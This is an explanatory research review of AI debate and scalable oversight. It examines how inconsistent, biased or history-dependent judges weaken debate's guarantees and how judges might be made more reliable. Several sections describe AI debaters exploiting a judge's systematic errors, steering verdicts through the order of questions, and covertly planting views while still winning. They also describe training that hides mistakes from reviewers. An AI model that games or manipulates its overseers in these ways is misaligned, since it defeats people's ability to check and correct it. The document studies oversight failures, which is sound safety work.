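The person keeps a running score of the evidence, which starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/q̄, and any failed check ends the review with a rejection. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable risk of accepting a false claim. If the claim is false, the expected score never rises from one check to the next, so the chance of ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ, whatever the model says and however it adapts. If the claim is true, the proof guarantees only that the chance of acceptance is at least the probability that every answer is adequate and every check correct, which is the product of all the a's and c's.

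Extra checks therefore have a downside. Zhang and colleagues give an example with q = 0.2 and an honest model that always answers adequately. The person gets the first check right with probability 0.985, and this falls by 0.001 with each further check as they tire. The aim is to keep the chance of accepting a false claim to at most 10 per cent and the chance of rejecting a true one to at most 20 per cent.

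| Number of checks | Highest chance of accepting a false claim | Highest chance of rejecting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 8.2% |
| 11 | Less than 0.00001% | 19.9% |
| 12 | Even lower | 22.0% |

Any length from 2 to 11 checks meets both targets. Each check after the second adds protection the person doesn't need and gives a true claim another chance to fail.

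A claim with many requirements can make both targets impossible to meet. If the schedule has 100 requirements and might break only one of them, a random check exposes the conflict 1 per cent of the time. A person who is right 98.5 per cent of the time would need 233 passes to keep the risk of accepting a false schedule at 10 per cent. The guaranteed chance of accepting a conflict-free schedule would then be about 3 per cent. Li and colleagues' protocol excludes arguments like this, which fail if any one part fails.

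Zhang and colleagues don't assume that mistakes are independent. The person may do worse after a long session or a confusing answer, provided that the chance of a correct check stays at least c after every possible history. The theorem therefore still holds under fatigue and order effects if their worst case is known. That worst case is hard to find because the bound must also hold when the model chooses its answers to mislead.

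Splitting a task into small checks can still reduce errors. In one example, a person checks the product of two matrices, either by multiplying them directly or by running five quicker tests with random numbers, each of which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. With the same total effort, direct multiplication could accept a wrong product up to 6.2 per cent of the time, above the 5 per cent target. The five tests lower this limit to 3.3 per cent and still accept a correct product at least 91 per cent of the time. The comparison depends on how mentally demanding each method is assumed to be. If direct multiplication is half as demanding as assumed, it also meets the target.

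The researchers' simulations used language models in both roles, so they don't provide an estimate of c for people. If c is the same on every check, it must be at least 0.894 to meet the targets in the table, because at least two checks are necessary and 0.894² is 0.80. By comparison, a judge who repeats 68 per cent of their yes-or-no answers, as people did with preferences between AI answers, gives their usual answer at most 80 per cent of the time.

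The model also doesn't transfer directly to debate. A schedule either has a conflict or it doesn't, so whether a check is mistaken doesn't depend on what the organiser thinks. In debate theory, the judge's answers define what is correct, so a mistake can only mean an answer that differs from the judge's usual one or from the one they would give under ideal conditions. Someone would have to choose one of those standards before measuring c.

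With a standard in place, voting could raise c, the probability that a check gives the right answer. If one person carries out each check and is right 89 per cent of the time, no number of checks meets both targets. If three people carry out each check and the majority decides, c rises to about 97 per cent and two checks are enough, provided the three make their mistakes independently. If they all make the same mistakes, c stays at 89 per cent.

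## Which inconsistencies break the guarantees?

Suppose debater A claims that a caffeine study is sound and supports the claim with 20 sub-claims, all true and all necessary. The judge always accepts 19 of them and always rejects the other, perhaps because it relies on a statistical method that looks like cheating to an outsider. This judge judges 95 per cent of the sub-claims correctly.

Suppose A's claim needs all 20 of its sub-claims to be true, and the judge always rejects one of them. A loses 5 per cent of the time if the verifier picks a sub-claim to check at random, but every time if debater B picks it and knows which one the judge will reject. Repeating the debate doesn't help, because B will pick the same sub-claim and the judge will reject it again. Predicting the judge doesn't help A either. A could say in the argument that the sub-claim is false, and then no challenge would succeed,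 but A would have conceded the whole claim.

So when an opponent chooses the question, the judge's average error rate matters less than whether the argument contains any sub-claim that the judge always gets wrong. If such errors affect one question in 100 and fall at random, an argument with 20 sub-claims has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one. With 100 sub-claims the chance is 63 per cent, and with 500 it is over 99 per cent. This is a problem for debate, because people want to use it on long arguments.

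Zhang and colleagues raise the same concern about using AI models to check other models' answers. Researchers usually report how well such checkers do on average, which can hide systematic failures. Language models agree well with human preferences overall, but they favour their own answers and are influenced by an answer's position and length. A system being checked could exploit these biases to pass. Zhang and colleagues would accept a model as a checker only if its chance of passing a false claim stays below a known limit, whatever strategy the other system uses.

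### Errors that stay the same

A judge who has a one-in-four chance of being wrong each time has the same average error rate as one who is permanently wrong about a quarter of all questions. In *Noisy sorting without resampling*, Braverman and Mossel (2007) worked out how much the difference between these two kinds of error matters for sorting n items by comparing them two at a time, when each comparison is more likely to be right than wrong.

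If repeating a comparison gives an independent answer each time, sorting n items is easy. Standard sorting methods need about n log n comparisons. Repeating each one about log n times and taking the majority answer gives the true order with high probability.

If each pair has only one answer, which never changes, no method can reliably recover the true order. When two items are next to each other in that order, every other item is either above both or below both, so comparisons with other items don't help to separate them. The only evidence is the single answer about that pair. If comparisons are right 75 per cent of the time, no method can order neighbours correctly more than 75 per cent of the time, and the chance of putting 100 items in exactly the right order is below one in a million.

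The order that contradicts the fewest answers is still close to the truth. Braverman and Mossel proved that, with high probability, every item ends up within a constant multiple of log n places of its true position. Two items that are far apart have many others between them, and comparisons with those others give indirect evidence about which of the two comes first.

If a judge compared 100 caffeine studies in this way, persistent errors would rarely rank one of the best studies among the worst, but they could easily rank the 50th above the 49th. The ranking could therefore support a conclusion that depends on the rough order, but not one that depends on the order of two neighbouring studies.

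This result assumes that the errors are random. Braverman and Mossel note that they don't have to be completely independent, because the proofs still work if each answer is likely to be right whatever the other answers are. But the sorting method combines many answers, while the verifier in a debate may check only one. An opponent who knows which comparisons the judge gets wrong can steer the debate so that the outcome depends on one of them, and the verifier then doesn't use the judge's correct answers about other pairs.

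### When a debater controls the history

We can write a fixed oracle's answer to a question z as O(z). If a judge's answers depend on what came before, we have to write O(z, h), where the history h is everything the judge has read and answered so far. Assuming a fixed oracle means assuming that O(z, h) = O(z, h′) for any two histories h and h′.

Suppose the final question is whether a mediocre caffeine study has a clear flaw. Debater A says it does and debater B says it doesn't. The judge must first rule on another study, which could be excellent or terrible. This judge is prone to contrast effects, so the mediocre study looks bad after the excellent one and acceptable after the terrible one.

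| Earlier study | Judge's answer on the mediocre study | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | It has a clear flaw | A |
| Terrible | It has no clear flaw | B |

Whichever debater, A or B, chooses the earlier study wins, and neither has to say anything false. With a fixed oracle, both rows would have the same winner, so choosing the earlier study would give neither debater an advantage.

The effect doesn't have to be this strong. Suppose the judge finds a flaw 60 per cent of the time after the excellent study and 40 per cent of the time after the terrible one. Over 101 independent debates, whoever chooses the earlier study wins the majority about 98 per cent of the time, so repetition amplifies the bias here.

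The proof still works if the history counts as part of the question, because O(z, h) is a fixed function of z and h together. But the verifier would then have to show the judge the history as well as the question. Late in a long procedure, the history is almost the whole transcript, which debate is supposed to spare the judge from reading.

### Adversaries that learned to steer people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, showed that a machine can learn which sequences push people towards a particular choice. They first trained a neural network to predict people's choices in an ordinary version of a task, then used reinforcement learning to train an adversary to steer that network. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people.

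In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiley face when they earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward, aiming to make people prefer one square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't just give the target more. The 157 participants still chose the target 70 per cent of the time. The adversary assigned rewards to the target when a person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that one.

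In the second task, people saw 350 shapes, one at a time. They pressed a key for the common shapes and did nothing for the rare ones, which made up a tenth of the total. The adversary could control only the positions of the rare shapes in the sequence, and it couldn't see people's responses. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people had been more likely to get them wrong.

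An extra 2.2 errors in 350 responses raises the error rate by only about 0.6 percentage points, but that is nearly four times the tolerance in the published version of the stochastic debate protocol.

In the third task, a game of trust, a person received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could send some to the adversary. The experimenters tripled whatever the person sent, and the adversary decided how much to return. One adversary, which played 209 people, tried to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, cut repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. Another, which played 155 people, tried to make both players' earnings equal. Each did better at its own goal than a random baseline.

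Steering was much less effective when the adversary had trained on the wrong kind of chooser. An adversary trained on the network that imitated people got that network to choose the target 76.4 per cent of the time, compared with 58.1 per cent for an adversary trained on a simple learning algorithm. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019), the source of the two-square task, found a similar pattern in simulations. A reward schedule designed for the right model of the chooser produced the target choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for a schedule based on common sense and 53 per cent for one designed for the wrong model.

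Debaters would probably have a good model of the judge, since the proofs require them to predict the judge's answers. If those answers depend on history, a debater who can predict them also knows which histories would change them.

Choosing squares for a cent a reward is very different from weighing arguments about a caffeine study. The experiments also had nobody opposing the adversary. In a debate, both sides can try to steer the judge, and some of their efforts may cancel out. But the example of the two studies shows that the rules can give one side more control than the other.

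Later work suggests that the first result didn't depend on one particular algorithm. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes a competition in which 3,521 people did the two-square task, each with one of several competing algorithms. One algorithm rewarded the target in a regular pattern and suspended the pattern when the person chose the other square. *Attractor Inversion* (2026) analysed small networks fitted to people's choices and found that adversaries exploit specific parts of the decision process. In the two-square task, only the response to an unrewarded choice changed significantly. A test of a person's overall behaviour could easily miss such a narrow weakness.

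### A judge who agrees with both sides

Some judges leave a debate without any right answer. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, state the condition that such judges violate. In their setting, one debater, the proposer, picks an answer to a question and argues for it. The other, the responder, tries to refute it. If each speaks once, the proposer can successfully defend answer y to question x when

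∃p ∀r: v(x, p, r) = y.

Here v is the judge's verdict, p is the proposer's argument and r is the reply. The formula means that the proposer has an argument after which the judge will settle on y, whatever the responder says. Lechner and colleagues require that exactly one answer to each question meets this condition, and define that answer as the right one.

| Judge | Proposer argues that the study is flawed | Proposer argues that it is free of flaws | Right answer |
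|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | Wins | Loses | Flawed |
| Agrees with whatever the proposer claims | Wins | Wins | None |
| Rejects whatever the proposer claims | Loses | Loses | None |

The survey evidence on acquiescence, and on people who would neither forbid nor allow something, suggests that judges of the last two kinds exist, at least for some questions. Completeness and soundness are guarantees about true and false claims, so neither is defined if the judge's answers don't determine which claim is true. A test-retest study wouldn't reveal the problem, because such a judge can repeat every verdict exactly.

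Lechner and colleagues also consider judges who do determine a right answer but occasionally misjudge a debate. They count how often the proposer picks the wrong answer while learning what the judge accepts. For any fixed number d greater than 1, they construct a problem in which the best learner that doesn't use randomness makes d mistakes if the judge never errs. If the judge gets k debates wrong, every learner makes at least a constant multiple of d × k mistakes.

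Ordinary learning from examples tolerates errors much better. A learner that is shown the answer each time, with k of those answers corrupted, can keep its mistakes to about k plus a term that grows with the square root of k, so its error rate approaches the corruption rate over time. In debate, the learner sees only the judge's verdict on the transcript, and its error rate may stay several times higher than the judge's. These are worst-case examples, so they show that some problems are this fragile, but not how common they are.

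### Letting one debater overrule the judge

In an online comment, Irving, who helped invent AI debate, gives two conditions for it to be safe. First, the full procedure would have to give safe results if people carried out every step, even with small disturbances. Second, training debaters would have to reproduce one of those results. Systematic human bias can break the first condition, and then the training makes no difference. But he thinks some protocols might compensate for certain kinds of bias.

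He proposed one such protocol in May 2025, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may mark some questions in advance, up to a fraction ε of those in μ. Whenever the verifier asks a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with his own.

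An honest Bob can correct the judge's mistakes, so Alice can't exploit them to win with a false claim, but when her claim is true, a dishonest Bob can use the same power to replace correct answers with false ones. According to Irving, when both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that would survive errors on a fraction ε of the questions. Chen and colleagues require a computation to be similarly robust.

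Suppose ε is 5 per cent and μ gives equal weight to every question in the argument. The argument with 20 necessary sub-claims fails, because Bob can overrule one answer, which is enough to defeat it. An argument that 66 of 99 papers support a claim survives. Bob can overrule only four of the judge's answers, and even if the judge has wrongly rejected another four papers, 58 of the 99 still support the claim.

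### Errors on which questions?

The protocol depends on what μ is, and Irving points out two candidates. The natural distribution is the questions people normally get, and the induced distribution is the questions trained debaters put to the judge. The two may be very different, because debaters might concentrate on strange questions that people almost never face. A judge could be wrong about all of those questions while rarely making mistakes in ordinary life.

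If no question comes up more than m times as often in debates as it normally does, the judge's error rate in debates is at most m times the normal rate. A judge who is normally wrong 1 per cent of the time could be wrong 10 per cent of the time if m is 10, and every time if m is 100. In the example with 20 sub-claims, B picks the fatal one 20 times as often as a random check would, which raises A's chance of losing from 5 to 100 per cent.

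Developers can find the induced distribution by watching which questions trained debaters ask. That doesn't tell them how often the judge is wrong on those questions. They may have better evidence about people's errors on ordinary questions, but they may not be able to specify the distribution of ordinary questions exactly.

Even with a known μ, Bob's list of marked questions would be far too long to write out. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. For each question, the verifier asks Cliff whether to reject the judge's answer, then resets him so that he can't adapt to what he has already heard. It also tests him on questions sampled from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid this.

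### Can anyone measure ε?

In a comment on the post, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that experiments can't establish ε because many of the questions we would want to ask the judge have no known answers. Consistency tests don't solve this, because they give only a minimum for the judge's error rate. They can show that ε is too small but not that it is large enough.

Dai also gave an example in which the protocol seems far too strict. Suppose the judge is an oracle that can tell whether any program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program that Alice can't analyse by herself. If μ covers all programs equally, only a tiny fraction of them are relevant to this debate, so Bob could overrule every answer that matters and stay well within his limit. Dai asked whether Bob gets to choose the questions after learning what the debate is about. He does in the version with Cliff,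 because the procedure starts with the question and then saves the copy.

In reply to the question about how to choose ε, Irving wrote that developers could sometimes pay for more accurate answers, for example from teams of experts with plenty of time, and compare the judge's answers with those. The comparison would help only if developers knew μ, which he agreed is hard to know. It would also miss any errors that the experts share with the judge.

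Irving's other suggestion was that developers raise ε until the protocol starts to obstruct useful work, then lower it slightly. He conceded that this "isn't amazing". It gives as much protection as the task allows, but nothing ensures that this is enough to cover the judge's actual errors.

### Training finds the errors that people miss

An opponent can exploit a judge's weaknesses without deliberately looking for them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that training on human approval concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper is about AI systems that do safety research, but the reasoning also applies to debate.

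Suppose a system makes 100 kinds of mistake, and a reviewer catches 95 of them. Training penalises the system for each mistake the reviewer catches, so eventually it makes only the other five kinds, and the reviewer catches none of them. The reviewer hasn't changed and would still score 95 per cent on a new test with the original 100 kinds.

Carro and colleagues use the term "judge hacking" for AI systems learning to exploit a judge's biases. Debate gives the other debater a reason to point out mistakes, which should help with those the judge overlooked. It helps much less with mistakes that the judge still doesn't recognise after an explanation. Bowkis and colleagues object that current oversight protocols assume one person can judge every sub-task clearly and correctly, whereas experts will disagree about some of them.

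A reviewer can have a good record and still miss these mistakes. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which a simple form of oversight had seemed to help. They suggest that people often answered the questions they knew and trusted the AI model on the rest. This gives good results on average while the model is mostly right, but nobody checks the model on the questions where people most need help, and there are more of those as models improve.

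### Debaters with other aims

A debater can also exploit a judge while giving only correct answers. Holland and colleagues study debaters that try to win while pursuing a second aim. In their example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe. Several sets of true evidence would show this, and the debater chooses one that hints at neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the correct verdict but also picks up a view about who is to blame.

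They analyse a simple version of this in the stochastic protocol, where debater A states the probability of each entry in a transcript. A knows a hidden fact with two possible values, and raises every stated probability by a small amount Δ for one value and lowers it by Δ for the other. If Δ is less than 1/(16d), where d is the number that sets the protocol's tolerance, A's chance of winning hardly changes. But the information that the transcript reveals about the hidden fact still grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until it levels off.

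With the published settings and a Lipschitz constant of 1, the largest such shift is about 0.04 percentage points. Δ²T then reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps, so probability shifts this small would reveal very little in a short debate. Choosing which evidence to present, as in the bridge example, could have a much quicker effect, although the theorem doesn't measure it.

This freedom matters more with a human judge than with a fixed oracle, because what a human learns in one debate can change their answers in the next. If the next debate is about who should pay for the bridge, the judge will already have heard part of the bridge's history in the first. A debater could therefore influence the second verdict without reducing its chances of winning the first debate.

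As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge a pattern of small errors as well as a single large one. The verifier averages the signed differences between A's stated probabilities and the judge's actual ones over a window of W steps. Random errors mostly cancel in this average but a persistent shift doesn't, so a longer window can detect a smaller shift, though it requires more work from the verifier.

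The check gives the same result whether A shifted the probabilities or the judge has changed since A learned them. Over a window of 100 steps, with the same settings, A loses if the average difference reaches about 0.017 percentage points, a tenth of the tolerance for a single step. A drift in the judge's standards can therefore make an honest A lose even when it stays within the single-step tolerance.

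## Can human judges be made to behave more like a fixed function?

The designers of a debate can choose who answers a question, what that person has seen beforehand and how the question is worded. Each choice can give human judges some of the properties of a fixed oracle, but it usually weakens another.

### A new judge for every question

A verifier can keep one question from affecting the next by asking each judge only once. A new judge isn't comparing the current study with the previous one and isn't tired from judging the last forty steps. If the verifier draws judges at random from a stable pool, their answers are also independent, as the stochastic oracle requires.

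Using fresh judges adds the differences between people to each person's own inconsistency. For the tasks that Abercrombie and colleagues studied, this added variation is modest, since annotators agreed with themselves only a little more often than with each other. It would be larger where people have lasting personal tastes, as with the annoying uses of "rather than". Fresh judges don't drift as they gain practice, but they always apply a beginner's standard. The order in which they read the debate and the wording of the question can still affect their answers.

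### Showing both orders

Randomising the order of the evidence gives a judge a stable probability of saying yes. Using each order equally often gives a less variable result from the same number of answers. For example, the judge who says yes 90 per cent of the time when the supporting evidence comes last and 30 per cent when it comes first should give six yeses in ten answers on average under either method. Getting five answers in each order reduces the variance of that count by more than a third, because neither order can come up more often by chance.

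Comparing verdicts across the two orders also helps show why a judge is inconsistent, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) does with AI models. A judge who expresses a stable preference with probability p each time gives conflicting verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. A judge who ignores the content and picks whatever comes first with probability q gives conflicting verdicts with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least one half. In that study, 55.4 per cent of swapped pairs produced different winners, so inconsistent expression of a stable preference can't be the only cause. On this model of position-following, one judge, Gemma, picked whatever came first about 88 per cent of the time. The test is inconclusive for judges whose verdicts conflict less than half the time, because either cause could produce that rate.

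With people, the second order needs either a long gap or a different judge, because they remember the debate they have just read.

The designers also have to decide what to do when the two orders give different results. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) had AI models compare texts in both orders and kept only the matching choices as training data. Designers of a debate can't discard the disputed step. They can treat it as undecided, but then they need a rule for which debater loses.

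### Asking for the claim and its denial

The same problem arises when some judges answer "Does the study have a clear flaw?" and others answer "Is it free of clear flaws?" Suppose the study counts as flawed only if the judges say yes to the first question and no to the second. The result is then "not flawed" both for judges who agree with everything and for judges who reject everything. This rule restores the single right answer that Lechner and colleagues' theory needs, but it does so by putting the burden of proof on the critic. The opposite rule would reverse the result in every such case.

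Asking the question in several neutral paraphrases averages out the effects of wording, just as shuffling averages out the effects of order. The probability of a yes is then an average over the whole set of paraphrases. Someone other than the debaters has to choose this set in advance, and if every paraphrase contains the word "flaw", the average will still include any bias that word introduces.

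Paraphrasing a judge's instructions can at least reveal whether its verdicts depend on the wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two AI judges a paraphrase of their original instructions, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Chance may have changed the majority in some close cases, since each majority came from only 20 answers.

### Written criteria, separate scores and hidden repeats

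Judges probably waver partly because they don't know exactly where the borderline is, and written criteria can define it. The designers of the caffeine review could replace "clear flaw" with "more than 20 per cent of participants dropped out, and the analysis ignored them". Judges would then look up two facts, as they would look up a library's version number. Pizzorno's near-perfect consistency when using detailed guidelines is encouraging, although his texts were also formulaic.

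*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found that AI judges can score consistently under fixed criteria and still judge poorly. LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each scored 300 answers three times, using the same five criteria. They gave the same score all three times for 97.3 and 92.3 per cent of the answers, respectively. But their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average score from nine people. The nine people's scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with one another. Tiwari didn't test the models without the criteria, so the criteria may not have caused the consistency.

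Scoring each debater's argument separately removes the effect of position on the page, but it makes close contests harder to decide. Yagubyan's judges scored pairs of good answers on a 10-point scale, and the average gap within a pair was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. A single score typically varied by about 0.6 points between repeats, which is more than either gap.

Hidden repeats, in which a judge unknowingly sees an old debate again, measure how much inconsistency the protocol has to tolerate, but they don't make judges more consistent. Repeating the same items every month would also reveal drift. Measuring one judge accurately takes many repeats. For a judge who repeats 80 per cent of their verdicts, 80 hidden repeats give a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and reducing it to 3 points takes nearly 700, so it's more practical to measure a whole pool of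 judges. Using repeats to select the most consistent individuals is risky, because someone who always sides with the last speaker will give the same verdict on every repeat that keeps the speaking order the same.

### Averaging one person's answers

A judge whose answers vary can also average them. Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people to guess eight percentages, such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States, and then asked for a second, different guess. Among people who guessed again immediately, the mean squared error was 555 for the first guess and 508 for the average of both. Among those who waited three weeks, it was 542 for the first guess and 447 for the average. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) ran a preregistered replication, *Measuring the crowd within again*, and averaging again improved accuracy both immediately and after three weeks.

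Averaging a person's repeated guesses seems to remove only part of the error. Suppose each guess contains a fixed error and a random error that is drawn afresh each time. Averaging two guesses halves the random part of the squared error and leaves the fixed part unchanged. With three weeks between guesses, the average squared error was 576 when the two guesses were scored separately and 447 when they were averaged. The difference, 129, is half the random part, so the random part is 258 and the fixed part is 318. More than half of the squared error would therefore remain however many guesses were averaged. The fixed share is probably even larger, because people had to give a different second guess, which makes them look less consistent than they are.

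In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) tried to reduce the fixed part too. They had 101 students guess the dates of 40 historical events. About half later simply guessed again. The others had to assume that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, and make a new guess based on those reasons.

| Second guess | Improvement from averaging (percentage points) | Pairs of guesses on opposite sides of the true date |
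|---|---|---|
| Same person, plain repeat | 0.3 | 7.9% |
| Same person, after considering why the first was wrong | 4.1 | 13.6% |
| Another person | 7.1 | 17.6% |

Averaging a person's own guesses helps most when one is too early and the other too late, because the errors partly cancel. Critics argued that the advantage of the special instructions disappears under accuracy measures that don't depend on how often people repeat their first guess exactly. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* describes a continuing controversy about how to measure the benefit of averaging and how robust it is.

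If the instructions do help, they do so by making people's second guesses differ from their first. Someone whose two guesses always matched would be perfectly consistent, but averaging the guesses would add nothing. A debate already gives judges reasons why their first impression might be wrong, but if they only answer yes or no, there is nothing to average unless they also give a probability.

### Withholding information that could bias the judge

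Forensic laboratories try to control what an examiner knows. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17 per cent of their own earlier judgements after being told falsely that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The examiners Ulery and colleagues studied changed 10 to 14 per cent of their decisions without any such information, so the false context may explain only part of the 17 per cent. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites broader and stronger evidence from a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

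A confession is irrelevant to whether two prints match, so a laboratory can withhold it from the examiner. The suspect's print is relevant but can still bias the examiner, who may start to see its features in a smudged mark from the crime scene. *Biased and Biasing* describes a procedure for such cases, called linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner studies the crime-scene evidence before seeing the suspect's material. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives three criteria for ordering the remaining information, with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant first.

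Some examiners object that context makes their decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by Bill Thompson, who modelled how irrelevant information could lower an examiner's threshold for declaring a match. In the model, the lower threshold can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. This argument is theoretical and doesn't measure how well withholding information works in a real laboratory.

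A debate could borrow the procedure by showing the judge the caffeine study before either debater describes it. It could also hide which answer the AI system prefers, which Recchia and colleagues' participants saw before they began their research. This gives every judge the same history instead of averaging over many. The procedure can't remove the influence of the debaters' arguments, because the judge needs them. The designers would also have to decide what counts as relevant, which the debaters may well disagree about.

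### Letting a model answer for the judge

Developers often train a model to predict human answers and let it judge in people's place. If the model's weights are fixed and it makes no random choices, it is close to being a function, because the same input almost always produces the same answer. Fatigue doesn't affect it, and earlier cases affect its answers only if they are part of its input.

A model trained on human judgments still learns from inconsistent people. Training can average out independent noise in their labels, but it keeps the effects of the layout and wording the annotators saw, as Kern and colleagues found with their classifiers. Human inconsistency also makes the model hard to check. Even a perfect predictor of people's usual answers would fail to match many of their new answers, so a mismatch doesn't show that the model is wrong.

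Most recent measurements are of general-purpose language models instructed to act as judges. These models normally choose their words partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how much. Yagubyan asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. At the usual temperature, 13.6 per cent of verdicts went against the judge's own majority verdict. At temperature zero, which should remove the randomness, the rate was still 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining reversals to small numerical differences in how the provider's computers run the model. But the experiment also shuffled the order of the answers, which may have caused some of the reversals.

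The models were inconsistent mainly on particular items, as the fingerprint examiners were. On 14 of the 29 pairs, an average of 2.9 per cent of verdicts went against the majority, compared with 23.6 per cent on the other 15.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found much lower consistency in Llama 3.1 70B, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-32B. When choosing between chatbot conversations, even the most consistent of the three, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3 per cent of the time. Haldar and Hockenmaier warn that turning off the randomness makes models less accurate, but in their test of factual errors in summaries, the loss was at most 0.7 percentage points, no more than the usual variation between runs. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

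### Reliable until the setup changes

A model that gives the same answer each time it gets the same prompt may still change its answer when the task is presented differently. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) tested this on the 3,000 tweets from Kern and colleagues' earlier experiment. They used two models from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o-mini), three from Meta (Llama 4 and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1) and two from Mistral (Medium 3.5 and Large 3). They varied whether a prompt covered offensive language and hate speech together, whether it contained one tweet or six, and whether it included a question about the model's confidence.

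The median kappa was 0.91 when nothing changed between runs and 0.76 between different designs. The human annotators had also responded to changes in design, which allows a direct comparison.

| Measure (percentage points) | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between designs, share of tweets labelled offensive | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Standard deviation between designs, share labelled hate speech | 2.7 | 5.1 |
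| Change in offensive labels when both questions appear together | −6.0 | +2.7 |

The models were 1.4 times as sensitive to design as people were for offensive language and 1.9 times for hate speech, although the two groups didn't see exactly the same designs. In the last row, the same change moved people and models in opposite directions, which is more troubling for anyone who wants to use a model as a stand-in. Models also differed from each other, as putting six tweets in a prompt raised the share labelled hate speech in three models and lowered it in four. Asking for confidence didn't solve the problem, because the request itself raised the share labelled offensive by 2.3 points.

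The order of the options causes similar trouble. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models at temperature zero. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability they measured, 0.992, but also the strongest position bias, with its share of verdicts for the first-listed answer 19 percentage points away from one half. In the 16 models they tested for consistency, swapping the order of the answers reversed a median of 9 per cent of verdicts on chatbot conversations and 17 per cent on a harder set of problems.

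Position bias also varies from study to study, so developers cannot measure it once and correct for it. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a judge named the same winner in 98.6 per cent of 493 identical repeats, but reversing the order of the options changed about 9 per cent of verdicts in each of two studies. The judge favoured the second option in one study and had almost no lean in the other. Results for better-known models also vary between Norman and colleagues and three other studies: *Tampered ML* (2026), which used research with planted flaws, *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, and *LLMAdBench* (2026), which used chatbot answers containing advertising.

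| Model | Position bias in Norman and colleagues | Result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 points, among the smallest | One of the most visible position effects in *Tampered ML* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.1 points | Chose the second summary in both orders in 794 of 908 order-affected cases in *BayesJudge* |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 points, fourth largest of 21 | The only one of eight judges with no detectable order preference in both conditions of *LLMAdBench* |

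The studies measured bias in different ways, and Norman and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning in some models, including GPT-5.4. Even so, finding no bias on one task is weak evidence that there will be none on another. The newest models Norman and colleagues tested date from March 2026, so the individual figures will soon be out of date.

*Tampered ML* suggests that position can affect a judge's choice even when one option is better than the other. When Claude Opus 4.6 preferred the sound version of a piece of research in only one of the two orders, its explanation in that order identified the planted flaw 92 per cent of the time. The model could find the flaw, but it still chose the flawed version when the order was reversed.

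### The cost of a predictable judge

Making a judge more consistent helps dishonest debaters as well as honest ones. A debater can learn only so much about a person's weaknesses, because people answer slowly and inconsistently. A model acting as judge can answer millions of questions during training, and an argument that fools it once will keep fooling it under the same conditions. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tests whether a model's internal activity while it judges options in one order can predict that swapping them would reverse its verdict. Such predictions would help developers find unreliable verdicts, but a debater could also use them to choose which verdicts to target.

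The designers could choose the order and wording at random after the debaters have finished writing, so that neither debater can tailor an argument to them. This works for the stochastic protocol, but in the deterministic protocol it also makes the judge harder for an honest debater to predict.

The alternative is to fix one version, which can make a judge consistent without making it accurate. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), AI judges compared videos edited by people with videos edited by AI, and their verdicts were highly consistent when the same order was repeated. But the human-edited video won 55.6 per cent of the time when it came first and 20.2 per cent when it came second. A developer who always used one order would get repeatable results, but whether people or AI appeared to edit better would depend on the order chosen.
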